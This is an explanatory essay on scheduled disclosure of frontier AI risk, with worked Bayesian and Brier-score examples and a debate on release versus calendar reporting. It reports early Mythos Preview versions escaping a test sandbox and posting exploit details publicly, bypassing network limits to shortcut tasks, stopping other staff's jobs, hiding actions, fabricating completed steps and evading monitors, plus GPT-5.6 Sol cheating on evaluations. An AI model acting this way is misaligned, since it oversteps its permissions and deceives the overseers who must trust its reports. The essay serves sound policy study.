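# Scheduled disclosure as a way to forecast frontier AI risk before release

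## What a disclosure schedule is and what a launch announcement leaves out

A disclosure schedule is an AI developer's advance commitment to report specific information about its models on set dates or at set points in their development. Proposals for such schedules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a few companies can afford to build. People outside those companies try to estimate how much harm a coming model could do, such as whether it could run a cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon, or act against its developer's instructions, but they can use only what the developer lets them see. Each scheduled report gives them a checkpoint (not the saved copy of a model in training that engineers call by the same name), where they can revise their estimate before the model is released, using Bayes' rule if they do it formally.

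Without a schedule, the first official news of a model is often its launch. The developer then publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the safeguards it built. System cards can be very thorough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, runs to more than 240 pages. But when Anthropic published it on 7 April 2026, its staff had already been using the model for six weeks.

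### One model, stage by stage

Before training a frontier model, the developer chooses an architecture and training data and decides how much training compute to use, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists current and upcoming training runs among the things a developer could report, though only to governments, because the details are commercially sensitive. Someone who waits for the launch learns nothing at this stage and may not learn much later. The training section of the Mythos system card, for example, describes where the data came from but gives no start date or compute figure.

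In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, and staff can watch its general ability grow. Anthropic writes that early indications in training suggested Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. It does not say when these indications appeared or in which phase of training, but they worried the company enough that it set up a kind of safety review it had never run before.

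Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant, in large part through reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. These attempts are also evidence of how the model behaves. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of them, summarised them with an older model, and found that Mythos Preview occasionally got round network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Those figures would have been useful to a forecaster of cyber risk as soon as Anthropic had them.

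Developers take snapshots of a model during development and run interim evaluations, which test capability or safety before the model is finished or released. Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview. It then kept the first deployable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. The team found no coherent misaligned goals, but it did find that this snapshot was better than its predecessor at finishing covert side-tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes fabricated steps it had not completed.

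On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. This stage, called internal deployment, is when a company uses its own model in-house, and it produced the most telling evidence. Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents". In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs as well. In a few rare cases, early versions tried to hide what they had done.

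The 24-hour review had missed the worst of this. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally. It changed the training in response and believes the final version is greatly improved. Anthropic's own view of the model changed during the six weeks, so they were more than a delay in reporting settled findings.

Internal deployment also carries risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, points out that before a model is released, a thief can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or it can misbehave inside the company's systems. METR argues that a lab that keeps its models secret until release exposes people to these risks without their knowledge. It accepts some delay in disclosure, comparing it to the handling of a newly found software flaw, which the finder need not announce on the day of discovery.

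The public first learned of Mythos by accident on 26 March, thirty days into its internal use. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. In the draft, the company said training was complete and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. A spokesperson then confirmed that early-access customers were trying the model. Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview twelve days later, on 7 April, but offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Ordinary customers first got a model of the Mythos class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026).

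The figure of "at least six weeks" between internal use and announcement comes from Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They count the 42 days from 24 February to 7 April. The interval varies a good deal between models. According to them, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. For GPT-5, they can cite only METR's three weeks of testing access, so the internal period may have been longer.

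Some models never launch. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that in August 2026 Anthropic described an internal model that seemed stronger than its best released one. Staff used "Model 2" heavily for coding and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it. A developer that writes system cards only at release will never write one for a model like this. Outsiders learned of Model 2 because Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report.

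### What starts the clock

A schedule needs a rule for when each report is due. Under a calendar trigger, a report is due on a set date, whatever the developer has done. Anthropic roughly follows this pattern. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its current safety policy, the company said it expected to publish one every three to six months. A milestone trigger ties the report to a stage of development, such as the start of training, the first internal use or the release. An event trigger sets a deadline that runs from an event, typically an incident or a material change in a model's risk. Incident reporting works this way in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large developers. The Forum defines it as a one-way notice to an authority after a qualifying event, as opposed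 to the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments.

These rules give very different results for the Mythos dates. Anthropic wrote in the February risk report that it had considered all of its models, "including those we run only internally", and it named Claude Opus 4.6 as its most capable. Mythos Preview went into internal use that month. The next report was three to six months away, so under the calendar rule alone the public would not have learned about the model before the announcement.

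Fixed quarterly dates would do better, though not reliably. If internal use begins at a random point in the quarter, a report falls inside a 42-day window a little under half the time (42 days out of about 91). A milestone trigger at first internal use would have produced a report on 24 February, but it would have contained little, because Anthropic had not yet learned most of what it later learned about the model's recklessness. An event trigger could have produced reports of the incidents as they happened, if someone had decided beforehand which incidents counted.

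Partly for such reasons, concrete proposals combine fixed schedules with reports triggered by events. Delaney and colleagues want a quarterly report to the regulator as a backstop, plus an update within 14 days whenever a change or an incident undermines the developer's existing argument that internal use is safe. They worry about relying on single events because internal models change constantly, and many changes that are each too small to report can add up to a riskier system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

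### What goes into a report, and who reads it

A schedule's main contents follow the stages above: notice that a training run is coming or has begun, the compute it uses, interim evaluation results, an account of internal use, and incidents. Internal use is the vaguest of these, and Charnock and colleagues try to make it more specific with questions a developer could answer. They ask what tasks the model does, whether it runs without human steering for seconds, hours or days, what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models rather than to others.

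The proposals differ on which incidents developers should report. Kolt and colleagues would include near misses, where harm could have occurred but did not. The Frontier Model Forum would mostly leave near misses to voluntary channels, arguing that overly broad duties produce so many reports that regulators overlook the serious ones.

Disclosures differ in who can read them as well as in what they contain. The public sees only what the developer publishes, and so do most independent forecasters, the people and research groups who put probabilities on what AI will do. Regulators can receive confidential reports, and California, New York and the European Union have all passed rules that call for some. Government testers get the model itself, which is better than a report. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test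 for cyber risk, loss of control and other dangers. In outside testing, an early snapshot became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Some people outside Anthropic therefore had a fair idea of what was coming, while forecasters had at most a leaked draft.

Auditors and other outside reviewers check a developer's claims, sometimes with access to internal material. METR, for instance, reviewed the part of the February risk report that deals with automated research. Anthropic published a partly redacted *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the day it announced Mythos Preview. *Alignment Risk Update* assesses the danger that the model might act harmfully on its own. Anthropic promised some external reviewers the full text and asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

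Most proposals accept that some information should go only to a limited group of readers. Kolt and colleagues would share details of training runs only with governments, but would share risk assessments and incidents with other developers and independent experts too. Delaney and colleagues put defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex, because describing the access controls would help those employees get around them. Charnock and colleagues favour high-level public summaries, with the sensitive parts going to auditors and regulators and, in some cases, to the public after a short delay. A confidential report may therefore improve a regulator's risk forecast without improving the public's.

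### Why the commitment comes before the results

A developer that chooses when to report can look at its results first, then publish good ones promptly and hold awkward ones until it has run more tests, found a fix, or launched the model. Outsiders can't tell whether silence means that nothing has happened. Committing to a reporting date before the results exist removes this choice. It also makes a missing report visible, because outsiders know when it is due.

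A developer can still control when it discloses a risk if the deadline depends on its own decision. In the safety policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic promised to publish a discussion within 30 days of "determining" that an internally deployed model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, but the policy set no deadline for making that determination. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* works through the dates. A determination on 24 February would have made the discussion due in late March, while one after 8 March would have made it due after 7 April, the day Anthropic published one.

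The critic finds it unclear whether Anthropic broke this promise. Anthropic separately promised to publish such a discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. The critic thinks it probably broke that promise, because several launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement. That argument depends on what counts as a "public" deployment, which the policy also left undefined.

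People who want more disclosure than this disagree about when it should come. Some would keep release as the main reporting date, because the tests then describe the model that customers will use. Others prefer fixed calendar dates, which also cover models that stay inside the company. Some go further and want developers to give notice before training starts and report again during it. Another proposal copies securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports (the 10-Q) and prompt notices of important events (the 8-K). Opponents of scheduled disclosure object that it burdens developers, reveals their plans to rivals and may push those rivals to go faster. Others consider it too weak, because developers write the reports themselves and outsiders can rarely check them.

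## How a scheduled report changes a forecast

Supporters and critics of scheduled disclosure both make assumptions about how much outsiders would learn from a report, and simple arithmetic is enough to check some of them. The main tool is Bayes' rule in its odds form. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives, a forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

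new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the forecast and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks. Milgrom (1981) defined neutral news this way in *Good News and Bad News*.

### A worked update

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's next model will cross a danger threshold, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. The developer then gives notice of an unusually large training run. The forecaster thinks this notice is twice as likely if the model will cross the threshold as if it won't, so the odds of crossing rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

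Some months later the developer reports an interim test. The test is positive for 75% of models that will cross the threshold and for 15% of models that won't. The likelihood ratio is 5 for a positive result (0.75 ÷ 0.15) and about 0.29 for a negative one (0.25 ÷ 0.85).

| Report | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Notice of a large training run | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
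| Notice, then a positive test | 5 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| Notice, then a negative test | 0.29 | about 1 to 15 | 6% |

A positive result raises the forecaster's estimate only to roughly even odds, even though the test catches three-quarters of dangerous models. At a prior of 18%, a model is four and a half times as likely to be safe as dangerous, so false alarms make up almost half of all positives.

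Before the result, the forecaster expects a positive with probability 26% and a negative with probability 74%. Weighted by those chances, the forecasts of 53% after a positive and 6% after a negative average to 18%, which is the forecaster's starting estimate. This average should always equal the current estimate, so a forecaster who expects the next report to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

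These ratios are made up, and the real ones for compute figures and interim tests are much less certain. They also depend on the hypothesis. In November 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by moving their forecasts earlier. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the assessment, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

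In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research completely. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

Most readers could not check the ratio themselves because Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders were updating their forecasts based on METR's judgement of material they couldn't see.

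### What the extra accuracy is worth

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. If a forecaster gives an event its true probability, p, the expected score is p(1 − p)² from when the event happens plus (1 − p)p² from when it doesn't, which simplifies to p(1 − p).

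A forecast of 18% has an expected score of 0.149. With the interim test, the forecaster has a 26% chance of moving to 53%, where the expected score is 0.249, and a 74% chance of moving to 6%, where it is 0.058. The average weighted by those chances is 0.107, so the test removes a little over a quarter of the expected error.

The compute notice looks worse on this measure because it raised the expected score from 0.090, its value at the original 10% forecast. Bad news about an unlikely danger often raises the score, because it moves the forecast towards 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict. A fair comparison looks at the expected score with and without a notice system, before anyone knows whether a notice will come. Suppose developers send large-run notices before 60% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, which gives the ratio of 2. The expected score then falls from 0.090 to 0.087.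 From the same starting point, the interim test alone would lower it to 0.072.

A better forecast score protects people only if it changes what someone does. Suppose that preparing for the model, for instance by patching vulnerable software, would prevent the entire loss and cost 30% as much as that loss. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 30%. Without the test, that probability is 18%, so a regulator does nothing, and the expected loss is 0.182 of the full loss. With the test, the regulator orders preparations after a positive result, which costs 0.3 in 26% of cases, or 0.078 on average. After a negative result it does nothing, and the dangerous models that the test missed add another 0.045. The total is 0.123, about a third less than without the test.

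The compute notice alone would have saved this regulator nothing, because 10% and 18% are both below the 30% threshold. The test wouldn't help someone whose preparations cost less than 6% of the loss, because they should prepare even after a negative result. It also wouldn't help someone whose preparations cost more than 53% of the loss, because they shouldn't prepare even after a positive result.

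A test result reduces the expected loss only if it arrives early enough for defenders to prepare. If it arrives too late, the Brier score still improves to 0.107, but the expected loss stays at 0.182. Suppose defenders need 60 days, and the developer releases a model 42 days after its staff start using it, which was the interval between first internal use and announcement for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A test result published on the first day of internal use would be 18 days too late.

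### How old the numbers are

Even when a report is published on time, its data are already out of date. If a developer reports every T days and publishes each report L days after the period it covers, the newest available data are L days old on publication day and L + T days old just before the next report. Their average age is L + T/2 days. For quarterly reports published 30 days after the quarter ends, taking a quarter as 90 days, the average age is 75 days and the maximum is 120.

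If a measure of capability doubles every *D* days, a figure that is *a* days old understates the current level by a factor of 2^(*a*/*D*). With a doubling time of 120 days, the factor is about 1.5 for a figure of average age and 2 for the oldest.

An extra day of publication delay does more harm than an extra day between reports, because it adds a full day to the data's average age instead of half a day. Switching from quarterly to monthly reports, with the same 30-day delay, would cut the average age from 75 days to 45. Publishing quarterly reports immediately would also cut it to 45, but the oldest data would reach 90 days, compared with 60 for the monthly reports.

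A doubling time of 120 days is realistic. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. At 129 days, the quarterly report understates capability by a factor of 1.5 on average and 1.9 at worst. Across the interval, the average factor ranges from 1.4 to 1.6. The doubling time since 2019 is longer. METR (2026) put it at 196 days, which would give an average factor of 1.3.

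A 30-day publication delay may be optimistic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered a period that ended on 16 March 2026 and came out on 19 May, 64 days later, according to Metavert. With that delay, the latest data in a quarterly series would be 109 days old on average and would understate capability by a factor of 1.8. Data published irregularly can be even older. METR's time-horizon page had its last logged update on 8 May, and its newest entries were 151 days old when Metavert read the data file. METR says a single measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks. It also publishes a model's figure only once the model is public, so forecasters can't use the figure to judge that model before release.

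A forecaster who trusts the trend can correct for age by multiplying the old figure by 1.5. The trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a larger error than the one caused by the quarterly report's age.

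The correction fails when a model jumps ahead of the trend. Cotra (2026) describes a case in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that period, which is roughly the average age of the data in the quarterly example, the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 instead of the expected 1.5. By early March, Cotra thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Some of the jump may be noise, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

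A factor of 1.5 also means different things at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of these tasks, and METR's figure for it was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. In their latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

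Age weakens reassuring reports more than alarming ones, at least while capability keeps rising. In the invented case, suppose the developer ran the interim test so early that a third of the models that would test positive today tested negative. The test then flags 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A positive result still has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the forecast to 53%. But a negative result lowers it only to 11% instead of 6%, and the regulator's saving shrinks by a third.

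The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). If they are right, a finding from last quarter that the risk was low may no longer hold.

### What outsiders can read into silence

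All of this assumes that the developer reports its result. If reporting is optional, the developer may prefer to keep quiet, but economists have a well-known argument that keeping quiet shouldn't work.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number and can't lie about it. If a box has no label, buyers should assume that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six. The seller can't gain from vagueness, so may as well state the true number. Milgrom reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide data about his product but can't falsify them.

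In what economists call unravelling, the AI developer with the safest test results would publish them first, to stand out from the rest. Outsiders would then think less of those that stayed silent, so the next safest would publish too, and so on until only the developer with the worst results had a reason to withhold them. Outsiders could treat an unpublished test as a failed one, so a disclosure schedule would add very little.

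The unravelling argument needs strong assumptions. Lying has to be impossible or easy to catch, which is a serious problem in itself for AI developers. Disclosure must also place little burden on the developer. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, gives costly disclosure as the first standard reason why unravelling stops short, and a developer may well fear that its test results will help rivals. The developer also has to know what its audience wants to hear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how uncertainty about this can make silence attractive. A high score on a hacking test might please customers and alarm a regulator, so a developer with both audiences could decide to publish nothing.

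The most important assumption for disclosure schedules is that outsiders know a result exists. Milgrom's decision-maker "can detect any withholding", and Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) tries to explain why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price even when it tells competitors nothing useful. The explanation that later economists took up is that investors can't be sure the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with nothing to report.

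In the invented case, the forecast stands at 18%, and outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the developer has run its interim test. The developer will publish a negative result and hide a positive one, so silence means that either the test has not been run or it came out positive. The probability of silence is 87.5% if the model is dangerous and 57.5% if it is safe, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Silence therefore raises the forecast to 25%. If outsiders knew the test was finished, silence would raise it to 53%.

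Since 25% is still below 30%, the regulator does not prepare when the developer stays silent. It doesn't prepare after a published negative result either. Its expected loss is therefore 0.182, the same as if the test did not exist, so the developer's freedom to stay silent removes the test's whole benefit to the regulator. The regulator would prepare after silence only if it were about two-thirds sure that the developer had run the test.

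A fixed due date can supply that knowledge. If the developer has committed to run a named test and publish the result by 1 June, then on 2 June outsiders know that it either has a result or has broken its commitment. Hiding a positive result no longer helps the developer, because a missing report looks just as bad. The regulator's expected loss falls to 0.123 even if it can't force publication, provided outsiders believe that the developer will have run the test and can't publish a false result.

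The commitment has to be specific. A promise to publish "any results we have" by 1 June lets the developer say it has none, which recreates Dye's problem. The same problem arises if the deadline is counted from an event outsiders can't see, such as the day Anthropic "determined" that an internal model posed significant new risks.

The developer also shouldn't be free to choose the test at the last minute. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) studies someone who tries to influence a decision by choosing what evidence the decision-maker will get. A developer that wanted to keep this regulator's forecast at 18% could report on time but pick a test so hard that no model would pass it. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, because the result would be the same whether or not the model was dangerous.

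Due dates also stop a developer from stalling. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to release one piece of news has to consider what other news may arrive.

Event triggers work differently, because most of the time there is nothing to report. Silence can reassure outsiders only if a company has something to lose by hiding an incident. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas model companies that risk lawsuits if they conceal bad news. They find that this risk discourages companies from announcing good news, but that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information out. A similar penalty for hiding incidents could give a quarter with no reported incidents a likelihood ratio below 1, which would lower the forecast.

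A developer may agree to scheduled disclosure partly because it expects the results to vindicate it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows, roughly, that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. Suppose a developer puts the danger at 2% and a critic puts it at 40%, and they agree on how accurate the interim test is. The developer expects the test to lower the critic's estimate to 26% on average, while the critic expects it to raise the developer's to 4%. Both can want the test on the schedule, but only before they see the result, because afterwards one of them will usually wish it weren't there.

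### Reports that repeat one another

A schedule produces a series of reports. Their likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if someone who already knew whether the model was dangerous could not predict any report better by reading the others. In the invented case, two positive results from tests that are independent in this sense would raise the forecast from 18% to 85%. If the second test simply repeats the first, including its errors, the forecast stays at the 53% it reached after the first result.

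Real tests probably overlap in part, because developers reuse the same tasks and testing methods, often on successive snapshots of one model. Suppose the second test copies the first result half the time and is independent otherwise. After a first positive, a second positive has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 instead of 5, so it raises the forecast only to 63%. Together the two tests provide about as much evidence as one and a quarter independent ones.

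The original update has the same weakness. Multiplying 2 by 5 assumed that the size of the training run doesn't affect the test's accuracy. But models from larger runs may do better on most tests, including models that never become dangerous. If the test flags 80% of the dangerous models from large runs and 25% of the safe ones, its ratio falls from 5 to 3.2. A positive result after the compute notice then raises the forecast to 42% instead of 53%.

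Different kinds of evidence can therefore be more useful than frequent evidence of one kind. After one positive test, an independent report with a likelihood ratio of only 2, perhaps a log of incidents during internal use, would raise the forecast from 53% to 69%. The half-copied second test raises it less, even though that test would be much stronger evidence on its own.

Other people's forecasts can also rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues published their revision on 10 November 2026 and Davidson published his two days later, both in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Someone who treated the two revisions as separate confirmations would count METR's evidence twice.

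## Report at release or on a calendar: the case for each

Under a release trigger, a developer has to report by the day it launches a model. Publishing a system card at launch is already normal in the industry, so such a law would mostly make an existing practice compulsory. A calendar trigger would require less familiar reporting, because it can also cover models that a company may never sell.

### The case for release

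A report at release describes the model that people will use. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training after its early misbehaviour, so an accurate report on the February version could still have misled readers about the April one. Developers also add safeguards to a finished model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and the harm a customer can do depends partly on how well these work.

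OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, makes release the main checkpoint. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Its staff would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk the deployed system poses.

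The developer also knows more by launch. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it could draw on six weeks of incidents as well as its first 24-hour review.

When reports are due at release, a company does the work once per model and has no report to write in a quarter without a launch. OpenAI would reduce the work further by setting thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation, so that a developer could release small improvements without re-evaluating the model.

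Another advantage of reporting at release is that releases are public. Outsiders can notice the same day if a developer launches a model without a system card, but they can't tell when a report on internal use is overdue.

Finally, a release trigger gives the developer a strong reason to finish the report, because it can't launch until it has reported. It also lets a regulator who dislikes the contents hold back the launch. This may be the best argument for a release trigger, but OpenAI's proposal would remove most of this leverage. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a launch. The developer would decide, and would then have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. CAISI would also have a statutory deadline, and if it missed that deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could launch without penalty.

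### Government testing before release

On 2 June 2026, the day OpenAI published its proposal, President Trump signed an executive order on the same subject, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.

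An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. If defenders need 60 days to prepare, as in the invented case in the previous section, 90 days is enough, but 30 is enough only if the developer then limits the model to its trusted partners for another month.

The government started holding up models before the framework existed. Anthropic released Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Washington made it disable both over a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic called the action disproportionate. According to Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the government let some American companies use Mythos again on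 26 June. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the review had ended and both models had been cleared by 1 July, a little under three weeks after the shutdown.

In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traced the request to conversations with two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology. Stan described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened.

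So officials can delay a launch without a formal licensing system, which supports reporting at release. The Anthropic episode also supports it because the dispute was about the safeguards on a finished product, which a quarterly report on a company's internal models could easily leave out. But the government acted only after customers had been using the models for three days.

Forecasters got much less from all this than the government did. The framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists:

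- The tests are voluntary and measure a model's offensive hacking ability, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported, some weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies.
- The framework covers top American models and exempts open-weight ones, which anyone can download, according to three people who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.
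- Only a selected group of technology companies saw a preview. More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the document, and they argued that secrecy favours the biggest labs, as Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described.

The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for key documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September, but later that autumn the White House refused to hand them over. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, based on the refusal letter.

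An uneventful launch is therefore hard to interpret. The model may have done badly on the hacking benchmark, which would be reassuring. The government may have found it dangerous and privately agreed on safeguards with the developer. Or the developer may never have submitted the model. A visible delay is more informative because it suggests that officials saw something they disliked, but outsiders still can't tell how serious it was.

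The exemption for open-weight models fits badly with a release trigger. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June because it controlled the computers running the model. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it can only stop their spread before release. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the top American ones. That may explain the exemption today, but it won't justify it if open models catch up.

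There is also competition over who tests first. In September the White House wanted American reviewers to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute did, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). If the American review takes its full 30 days, a second government gets its evidence later, perhaps too close to launch to use it. OpenAI's proposal would instead leave companies free to share models with outside testers before or during the official review.

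Testing that can delay a launch also attracts political attention. In November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, about the Commerce Department's centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre is supposed to be independent, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That doesn't mean anyone altered a result, but a forecaster who hears only that a model has been "cleared" has to judge the people who cleared it as well as the test.

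### The case for a calendar

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before launch is inadequate for AI because a model can do harm before it has any customers. It explains why such testing seems natural by comparing it to crash-testing, which car makers do before selling a car because the main danger is to the people who will ride in it.

*Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, Greenblatt's post of 27 August 2025 on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a fuller argument about when the law should require companies to disclose. Greenblatt says that AI companies are often in a tremendous hurry to deploy, and that deployment is already complicated. Anything that blocks a launch will therefore come under great pressure to be finished on time, even if its quality suffers. If a risk report can block a launch, safety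 staff will rush to write it and will probably drop more useful work to do so.

The best argument for reporting at release is that the developer's eagerness to launch makes it finish the report, but that eagerness doesn't ensure that it does the report well.

Greenblatt also argues that most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment. Before a company launches a model, its staff have very likely used it for a while, and a thief could already have stolen it. A report published just before launch therefore comes after much of the danger it is supposed to describe.

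Tying reports to release may also mislead people into thinking that a model is safe until the company sells it. Greenblatt argues that even people who know internal use is risky may start to act as though it weren't, because all their procedures center on the launch.

Finally, a rule tied to launches has no natural way to cover models that a company never releases. Outsiders most need to hear about these models when they are far ahead of the public ones, for instance more than a year ahead at the pace of progress in 2025. Such a gap could come from secrecy or from AI that speeds up AI research.

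The weakest part of this argument is the claim about rushed work, a prediction about company behavior for which Greenblatt offers no data. The 24-hour review that held up Mythos Preview's internal deployment gives the claim some support, since the review missed the most serious problems. The claim about internal risk is convincing for theft and for models that misbehave inside a company, but much less convincing for criminals who use a public model to break into hospitals, since they usually have to wait for the launch.

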